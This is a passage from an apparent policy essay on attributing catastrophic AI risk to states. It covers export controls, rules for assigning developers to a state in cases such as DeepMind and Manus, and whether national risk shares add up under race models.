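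The International Court of Justice went further in its 2025 climate opinion, holding that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be a wrongful act. The failure can occur "through fossil fuel production", consumption, granting exploration licences or providing subsidies (United Nations). A government's duty to regulate private companies therefore extends to those that drill for fossil fuels. In a joint declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland added that state actions that reinforce dependence on fossil fuels directly contradict states' obligations.

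If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, it would treat an export licence or a subsidy for a chip factory as the supplier state's own conduct and would not need Article 16. The Court also held that a state must have caused damage to owe reparation, but not to be responsible, so a state could be responsible for careless licensing before anyone was hurt.

The analogy is limited because the Court was applying detailed climate treaties and a body of scientific findings about greenhouse gases, and frontier AI has no equivalent of either. The Court also said that such conduct "may" be wrongful, and did not decide how much of the harm from exported fuel should be attributed to the exporter. A drafter could use the passage to explain why enabling states should have duties, but, as with emissions, the size of a state's exports would not show whether it had breached them.

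### Suppliers as a cause of risk and a check on it

Suppliers make the danger possible, can foresee it, and profit from it. Nvidia earns around 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. If a state accepts the tax revenue and jobs from this trade, it seems fair that it should help pay to make the product safe.

The argument from profit is weaker for some suppliers than for others. Bouwer and her co-authors warn that fuel production does not always benefit the producing state, especially where the revenue goes to multinational companies. Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, so charging Taiwan for TSMC's profits would burden people who receive only part of those profits.

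How much a state's economy depends on the chip industry also matters. In *Who Gets to Pollute?*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Jawad Khalid argues that CBDR largely leaves out fossil fuel production. He would set producers' duties according to their wealth and their reliance on fuel revenue, so Norway would stop issuing new drilling licences while Nigeria would get more time. The five main chip suppliers are all rich by world standards, so wealth would do little to distinguish them. But Taiwan's economy relies on chips far more than the Dutch economy relies on ASML.

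The more serious objection to counting exports is that supplier states are also among the few that can restrain a dangerous developer. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Supplier states can also attach conditions to sales, and a measure that only counted exports would not account for them.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier exports 100 chips a year to a buyer that admits inspectors in return. Each chip adds 1 unit of risk if uninspected and 0.5 if inspected, so the exports add 50 units. The supplier then stops selling to improve its score, and the buyer builds 60 chips a year at home without inspectors. Risk rises to 60 units, while the supplier's score, which counts the chips it exports, falls from 100 to zero. With these figures, an export ban raises risk if the buyer can replace more than half of the lost chips.

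No buyer of advanced chips could currently replace that many. Huawei's output is equivalent to 4% of Nvidia's worldwide output, which is a larger share of what Chinese customers alone might buy. But even if those customers would have bought only a fifth of Nvidia's chips, Huawei could replace only about a fifth of their purchases. So for the next few years, the fear that rival suppliers would fill the gap is a weak reason to exempt exporters.

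Over a longer period, it is reasonable to fear that China will replace its foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, which gives Beijing a strong motive to build its own industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Supporters of a treaty to limit fossil-fuel production have a similar worry, and want limits on demand as well as supply so that drilling does not move to states outside the treaty. Replacing ASML would take China many years, whereas an oil buyer can find another seller within weeks. But once China had replaced ASML, the Netherlands and its allies would permanently lose their main means of restraint.

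A more sensible supply measure would score exports lower if they came with enforceable conditions. It would then depend on evidence about safety practice, which is much harder to collect than customs records.

### American and Chinese export controls

The two leading AI powers already control what leaves their territory, though neither designed its controls to measure or share out global risk.

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced computing in October 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over many chips and machines that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, extended this approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

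In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for AI chips worldwide and controlled exports of some models' parameters. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026, another change loosened controls on sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the recipient must screen remote users. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of denial, so a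 Chinese developer might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but not in Kuala Lumpur.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes for AI chips:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
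- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a danger of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.
- BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

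According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In effect, a chip in Malaysia counts as Chinese for American licensing if a Chinese company rents it.

These export controls are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. BIS justified the January rule by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The licensing test is much the same for a careful Chinese laboratory as for a reckless one, and it doesn't apply to American laboratories that buy chips at home, even reckless ones.

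China's approach mostly concerns technology rather than hardware. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26. The prohibited group includes core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips whose components are stacked or placed side by side.

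Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, add that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's reasons included preventing misuse by non-state groups and keeping AI under human control. These reasons are closer to a risk treaty's concerns than anything in the American rules.

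The ministry counts something as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Companies that want to publish new technology openly would get a licence almost automatically. Treating open release this leniently makes commercial sense for China, whose developers have won users abroad with open models. It is an odd way to limit risk, because a company can withdraw a model from a customer's servers more easily than from the internet.

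Public comment closed on 15 November. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

On the registration form under Announcement No. 48 (2026), exporters must state the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. American licence applicants for the H200 must report how many units they have shipped to domestic customers and list certain remote users. A treaty body measuring states' contributions could build a fairly good account of supply from records like these if Washington and Beijing agreed to share them, but neither has offered to.

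### Taiwan's place in a treaty

A supply account that left out Taiwan would have a large gap. Taiwan lost its place in the United Nations in 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Only about a dozen states recognise it. It is not a party to the climate convention or the Arms Trade Treaty, and it could not join an AI treaty open only to UN members.

Assigning Taiwan's chips to China, which claims the island, would work poorly because Beijing does not control TSMC and would be unlikely to accept the world's highest fabrication score. Assigning each chip to its designer's home state would be easier to negotiate, and would move most of the score to the United States, whose rules already apply to TSMC's exports. Taiwan's government, which can send inspectors into the factories, would then have no duties under the treaty. Even without a treaty, it began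 requiring licences in 2025 for shipments to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

Taiwan could also take part under another name. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to a Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity", with obligations in both. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear material for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States. A treaty could create a similar category for chip-producing territories and require them to report exports and admit inspectors. China would have to agree to this if it joined the negotiations, and it may well refuse. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but Beijing's opposition has kept it out since 2017.

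## Which state answers for a company that works across borders

Companies train almost all frontier models, and international law does not normally treat what a company does as an act of its state. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Private conduct is attributable when a government directs or controls it, or has given the company official powers. Ownership alone is not enough, so a government could hold every share in an AI laboratory and still not be responsible for a training run that the laboratory's managers decided on themselves.

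### The duty to supervise private developers

States nevertheless have to take reasonable care that private activity on their territory does not harm other states. Ridings's *La diligence due en droit international* traces this duty of due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the treatment of foreigners. In the best-known dispute, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the ship captured or sank more than 60 merchant vessels. Arbitrators ruled in 1872 that Britain, which was neutral, should have stopped it from leaving. Britain paid the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

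The modern duty is more specific. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, says the Court's climate opinion calls for legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, with enough vigilance to make them work. A government can't set its own standard of care. According to a commentary from Columbia Law School, the International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunal both hold that the standard is objective and depends on factors such as the available science and the risk of harm.

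*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this kind of duty to AI through the human right to life. Human rights law places no direct legal duty on private developers, but it requires states to protect people, including those abroad, from threats that private companies create. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for significant damage from activities "originating in their territory or under their authority or effective control". Druzin and his co-authors conclude that a state must keep assessing the danger from AI and regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision. If an AI system kills people, the state must investigate and prosecute those responsible.

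The weakest step in this argument concerns uncertainty. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to life, which nobody can prove for a model that doesn't exist yet. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious and irreversible harm. They have some support from the UN's Human Rights Committee, which has considered deaths from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead and says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. However, the committee was writing about the environment when it endorsed a precautionary approach, and the three lawyers extended that approach to AI themselves. They also want developers to have to prove their products safe before selling them, but acknowledge that this reading of the principle lacks international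 support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in that way in 2010.

Due diligence can't measure how much a state contributes to AI risk. As with emissions, a government that takes enough care meets its duty, however much risk its companies add. Several governments can also owe the duty for the same model. A UN human rights report summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* applies states' duties to the design, development, sale, deployment and operation of AI, and each of these can happen in a different country. To score every state, drafters need a rule that links each developer, or each training run, to a state.

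### Six possible connecting rules

Place of incorporation is the simplest rule and has the best-known precedent. The Barcelona Traction company was founded in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by Belgium's account owned 88% of the shares. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1970. It held that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. In this case that state was Canada, which had stopped pursuing the matter.

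An official can apply this rule by checking a register, and it always gives exactly one state. But *Barcelona Traction* decided which state may bring a claim when a company is injured, not which state answers when a company injures others. A state with no right to claim on a company's behalf may still be the one best placed to restrain it. The International Law Commission softened the rule in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. Under these, a company takes the nationality of another state if nationals of that state control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it has no substantial business where it is incorporated. A company can therefore keep the nationality of a state it chose for convenience by having a real office and customers there.

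A headquarters is harder to fake than a registration, because directors and senior staff have to work somewhere. A rule based on headquarters assigns a developer to the state whose government can summon the people who decide whether to release a model. The rule leaves out the company's activities in other countries, and it works poorly when management is divided between two countries.

A majority-ownership test works for a subsidiary with a single parent but often fails for the parent itself. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, no shareholder had a majority. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, and the non-profit foundation that appoints the board held about 26%. A test of effective control would still have assigned OpenAI to the United States, because the foundation is American. But control is a matter of degree, and each government defines it to suit its own purposes. *The Meta-Manus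 deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese investment rules under which an investor has control if it owns more than half of the shares, has enough votes to materially influence decisions, or can materially influence a company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A large customer might meet the last condition.

Counting by data centre location assigns a training run to the state that can send inspectors and cut off the power. This method does not account for who designed the model or who will own it. A developer can also divide one run among sites in several countries.

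The location of a company's staff is a better indicator of where its know-how is, and tax authorities already have payroll records. But a headcount gives a leading researcher the same weight as someone who maintains the website.

Counting by place of deployment assigns risk to the countries where people use the model. This makes some sense for misuse, because catching a user would fall to the local police. It makes much less sense for loss of control, which could happen before a developer releases anything. It would also assign risk to a poor country for buying software that others designed.

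### What happened with ships and satellites

Shipping had the same problem long before AI. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and on the high seas that state is mainly responsible for regulating it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state but doesn't define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the lack of a genuine link doesn't entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality.

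Shipowners choose flags for low fees, low taxes and light rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although owners in Greece, China and Japan have the largest fleets. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. An AI treaty that assigned responsibility by place of incorporation would encourage developers to choose states the same way, and a small state could sell them registrations even if it had no engineers who understood what they were building.

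Some of these registries now have good safety records, largely because port authorities began working together in the 1980s to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. The state where a model is sold can play a similar role. The European Union's AI Act already applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. This approach doesn't help with a model that its developer never sells.

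Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and continually supervise what the company does there. The 1972 Liability Convention defines a "launching state" as any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution. If there are several launching states, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The state that pays can recover money from the others, and they may agree in advance on how to divide the cost.

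Canada is the only state that has claimed under the convention. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. States have also argued about which states count as launching states. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it was not the launching state for satellites that the Dutch company New Skies had taken over in orbit, though it accepted responsibility for supervising them.

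For AI, a drafter could write a similar rule covering every state whose company carries out or commissions a training run, or that provides the territory or data centre for it. A company could not avoid the rule by registering elsewhere, since the new state would be added to the list and the old ones would mostly stay on it. The host state would have good reason to demand insurance and inspection rights before it let a developer train a model there. But liability only works if someone is left to claim and someone can afford to pay, which a global catastrophe might rule out. The 1967 treaty's duty to authorise and supervise would therefore probably do more good than the duty to compensate.

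### One training run under eight rules

In this invented example, a laboratory carries out a single training run. Its parent company, in state A, owns all its shares and commissioned the run. The laboratory is registered in state C, where 40 of its 100 researchers work. The other 60 work in state A, along with its managers. The data centre used for the run is in state B. Once the model is on sale, 30% of its use is in A, 5% in B, 15% in C and the rest in other countries.

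| Rule | A | B | C | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's incorporation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory's headquarters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority ownership or effective control | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Location of the data centre | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Location of research staff | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Place of deployment | 30% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Launching-state rule, liability to a victim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
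| Launching-state rule, equal split afterwards | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Each of the three states can choose a rule under which it answers for nothing, but under another rule it would answer for the whole run. Only the launching-state rule makes all three fully responsible, so its shares add up to 300%. This total is harmless for liability, because a victim with $90 billion of damage can collect only $90 billion, whichever state pays first. It would be a serious error in a table of national scores, because every run with three launching states would count three times.

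The equal split brings the total back to 100% but has little else in its favour. State B rented out a building and supplied electricity, while people in state A chose the model's design, its safety tests and its release date. If the measure is meant to show where the decisive choices are made, A should get most of the score. This supports using effective control as the main rule, perhaps with a fixed fraction of the score for the host state.

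### Google DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind, which is responsible for the Gemini models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and large teams in California. The parent company, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware and managed from California, and its two founders hold about half of the shareholders' votes.

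The incorporation rule is hard to apply to Gemini because an official would first have to decide which company in the group is the developer. Britain would answer for all of Gemini if the developer is the British subsidiary, and for none of it if the developer is Google. A rule based on headquarters has the same problem. Under a staff count, Britain would answer for a substantial share. Google trained the first large Gemini model across several data centres but didn't say where they were, so outsiders can't apply the data-centre rule with any confidence.

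Corporate control gives the clearest answer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had rejected a long effort by DeepMind's leaders to gain more legal independence, which suggests that the parent makes the important decisions. Stanford HAI seems to take the same view, since it credited Britain with only one notable model in 2025. But a score of zero would be odd for a country with one of the world's leading laboratories in its capital. Britain can question the laboratory's managers and pass laws that bind its London office, whether or not Alphabet's shareholders agree. Since January 2022, it has also had the power to make buyers notify ministers of AI takeovers, which it lacked when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

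### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on a computer. According to the timeline in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect developed the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. They raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved their headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. By December they had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Axios' *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026) reports that Manus had its legal domicile in the Cayman Islands when Benchmark invested.

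Meta, an American company, announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* recounts that Meta promised to close Manus's remaining operations in China and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests". By then the incorporation, headquarters and staff rules all assigned Manus mainly to Singapore, the ownership rule was about to assign it to the United States, and no rule in the table assigned it to China.

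China still claimed authority over Manus. On 27 April 2026 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) attributes the decision to the origin of the technology, including where the engineers developed it, where they gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese company. This is a lawyers' reconstruction, because the published order gives no reasons. Chambers notes that the order prohibits a foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", which may mean that the regulator was looking at something wider than one company's shares.

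A company can't easily escape a rule based on origin by moving. Asia Times observes that when Chinese companies relocate to Singapore, their engineers, code and data often stay behind. But the rule has no obvious limit, because nobody can tell in advance how much Chinese history makes a company Chinese, or for how many years. Britain could use the same reasoning to claim Gemini, since DeepMind was founded in London.

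Enforcement turned out to depend on China's power over assets and people within its territory. A European lawyer told Wu, Chen and Baptista of Reuters that the move to Singapore would make the order harder to enforce, though China could still act against Meta's assets in China. AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’* mentions a report that two co-founders could not leave China during the review.

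Manus told users in August that it was separating from Meta, and in October its parent company completed a funding round of more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Control has therefore probably moved back towards China, though possibly no single investor has it. Under the buyback plan that DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus* summarised in July, Tencent would become the largest shareholder but would not have a controlling stake, and Manus would remain an independent Singapore company.

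Even the incorporation rule now gives an uncertain answer for Manus. Morgan Lewis wrote in May that the original Chinese company no longer existed. Five months later, *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026), a report for China's *National Business Daily*, named Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as the parent. A treaty official assigning Manus to a state would first have to find out which account was right.

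Manus itself matters little for catastrophic risk, because at its launch it ran largely on models that other companies had trained. The case is more useful as evidence of what governments will say about a company's nationality. China treated Manus as Chinese to keep it, and would have less reason to do so if the company's work counted towards China's score. Similarly, US export rules treat a data centre's customers as Chinese if their ultimate parent is in China. A treaty could hold governments to these claims by counting a company towards a state's score if that state blocks a sale or restricts an export on the ground that the company or its technology is national.

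### American developers in the Gulf

In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Saudi Arabia has followed a similar plan through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund set up. In November 2025, Humain agreed to develop a 500-megawatt site with xAI. That month, the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions.

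Under the data-centre rule, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would rise in the rankings as they completed more data centres. Counting chips by owner would often give a different result from counting them by user, because a Gulf company may own chips that an American developer rents. The control rule would assign an OpenAI model trained in Abu Dhabi to the United States, where OpenAI's managers are based and where officials decide whether more chips may be exported.

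Host states can fairly object that they see very little of the computing done on their territory. An inspector in a Gulf state could measure the electricity and count the chips but might not know what the chips were computing, especially if the operator refused access to its software. The host may also not be able to tell a training run from ordinary customer use, which adds a different kind of risk. It would be unreasonable to hold the host fully responsible for a model it was never allowed to examine.

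The host state should still score above zero, because it chose to provide the land and power, earns money from them, and can close the site. Its governing elite may also have close ties to the local partner. If a government instructed G42 or Humain to carry out a dangerous run, the conduct would be attributable to the state, and its responsibility would extend beyond due diligence. Ownership alone would not make either company's conduct attributable. A sensible treaty would give the developer's home state most of the score and make the host answer for what it can check, namely who uses the site, how much power they draw and whether inspectors can get in.

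### Researchers who trained in one country and work in another

People move between countries more easily than data centres do. MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank in Chicago, produced the best-known figures on AI talent by tracing researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treated these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field. The series ends with the 2022 conference.

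| Country | First degree there, 2019 | First degree there, 2022 | Working there, 2019 | Working there, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 47% | 11% | 28% |
| United States | 20% | 18% | 59% | 42% |

The United States kept a larger lead among the highest-ranked authors. Of those MacroPolo ranked in the top 2% in 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

Later studies suggest that the United States and China both now have many AI researchers to draw on. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at an American institution. But Chinese laboratories now depend less on people who have been abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's main papers had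 never left China to study or work.

On the 2022 figures, China would score 2.6 times as high as the United States if a treaty counted the researchers each state had educated, but the United States would score 1.5 times as high as China if it counted those each had attracted. Neither count measures risk, because most conference authors don't work on frontier models, leading laboratories publish less than they used to, and a researcher who finds ways to keep models under control counts the same as one who makes them more capable.

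The argument for attributing a model's risk to the state that educated its developers is that the model would not exist without the skills they learned at that state's universities. But a mathematics degree has only a distant connection to any particular model, and a government that paid for the degree has no say in what the graduate does ten years later in San Francisco. Attributing risk this way would burden countries that had already lost the people they trained, and would give them a reason to teach fewer students or stop graduates from leaving.

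The attracting state is a much better candidate for responsibility because it issues the visas and can regulate the laboratory where the researcher works. But if the measure already includes that laboratory's models or compute, adding its staff would count the same work twice against the state. Headcounts would be more useful for dividing one laboratory's score between two countries, as in the Google DeepMind case. Even then, drafters should count only the people who work on frontier models, wherever they went to university.

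## Whether national contributions to catastrophic risk can be added up

Even if governments agreed which state answers for each developer, they would still have to combine the states' contributions. A claim that one state is responsible for 30% of the world's AI risk makes sense only if all states' contributions add up to the total risk. A quantity is additive when the amount for a group equals the sum of the amounts for its members, as with tonnes of carbon dioxide.

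People take a percentage share to mean that all the shares sum to 100% and that if a state with a 30% share stopped, 30% of the problem would go away. Both are true of an additive quantity. When a quantity isn't additive, as with methane's warming effect, Shapley values still sum to the total, and leave-one-out contributions still measure how much of the problem would go away if one state stopped, but usually no method does both.

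### Independent risks

Risks are independent if one state's activity has no effect on the chance that another's ends in catastrophe. The world then escapes only if it escapes the risk from every state, so the total is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that state i's activity causes a catastrophe, and Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

If three hypothetical states pose independent risks of 10%, 5% and 1%, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.846, so the total risk is 15.4%. Adding the risks gives 16%, which is slightly too high because it counts outcomes in which more than one state would have caused a catastrophe more than once. The error of 0.6 percentage points is too small to matter in drafting a treaty.

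The error matters more when the risks are larger. If two imaginary states each pose an independent risk of 50%, the total is 75%. Removing either one lowers the risk to 50%, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of 25 points, which leaves 25 points of the total assigned to neither state. The Shapley value averages what a state adds when it is counted first (50 points) and when it is counted second (25 points). This gives each state 37.5 points and accounts for all 75.

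Independent risks can be added exactly if each probability p is first converted into a hazard, −ln(1 − p). A risk of 50% is a hazard of 0.69. Two such hazards add up to 1.39, which converts back to a probability of 75%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this scale to model competing AI companies, with a hazard of 1% a month adding up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%. National shares would therefore be no great problem to calculate if AI risks were independent, but they probably are not.

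### When states race

Suppose two rival states would each pose a 2% risk of catastrophe if developing AI alone, because they could take their time, but each poses a 6% risk when they compete. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%, compared with 4.0% without competition. Competition therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total risk.

| Method | Each state | Sum |
|---|---|---|
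| Each state alone | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out, if the rival keeps hurrying | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Leave-one-out, if the rival slows down | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| Shapley value | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The two leave-one-out rows differ because they make different assumptions about what stays the same when one state is removed, and it is unclear which assumption is right. If the other state's behaviour stays the same, the contributions nearly sum to the total. But a state with no rival would presumably slow down, and removing either state would then cut the risk from 11.6% to 2%. In that case the contributions sum to 19.3 points, well over the total, because each state's score includes some of the risk created by the other's haste.

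Should a state be held responsible when it provokes a rival into rushing AI development? A government can foresee that a rival will respond, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But the rival's government also made a choice. The paper also disputes that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, and if that is right, neither government can claim it had no alternative.

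Some evidence suggests that people do respond this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. This result may not apply to governments, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

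### The race model and its successors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can produce a disaster that every team wants to avoid. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, is how much each minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

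Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table uses illustrative values of μ = 1 and e = 1.

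| Teams | Disaster | Leave-one-out, each | Sum | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 67% | 17 | 50 | 22 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 25 | 16 |

The leave-one-out contributions sum to twice the risk when there are two teams, but to less than a third of it when there are five. A treaty body couldn't correct this with a fixed multiplier, because whether the sum is too high or too low depends on how many teams are racing.

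Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two teams falls from 50% to zero, though neither team is less capable. Enmity exists between teams, so an inventory of one state's chips or models would not include it.

In the model, with the same illustrative values, two teams that know their own capabilities, or everyone's, face a risk of 67% instead of 50%. A treaty body that published capability scores might therefore make a race more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The results differ largely because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up or pause at any time. The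 second assumption seems closer to how AI companies and governments behave.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm exceeds the threshold. If the hazard is low, the only equilibrium (behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) is racing. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, both are possible. The same two firms, with the same technology and profits, could then either race or pace, so no measurement of either firm would show how much risk the pair creates. Only the leader's capability counts towards the risk, so the weaker firm adds none directly, but its presence may make the leader hurry.

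Other recent models differ on whether danger makes competitors careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, and when they can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to give up first. A leave-one-out calculation depends on what one state would do if another withdrew, and these models would lead to different predictions.

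In Gan's model of a race between three American companies, the companies get through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow down somewhat in response, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the reduction under the common rule, so the three companies' individual contributions would add up to only about four fifths of the benefit of acting together.

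Gan also divides the excess risk between the contest for commercial leadership and each company's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first lowers risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the neglect is removed first, risk falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders, its Shapley value, is 65%. But if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average drops to 44%, and the contest is no longer the larger cause. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show that the larger cause can change with the assumed level of danger, even if the model stays the same.

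### When a developer can't act without a supplier

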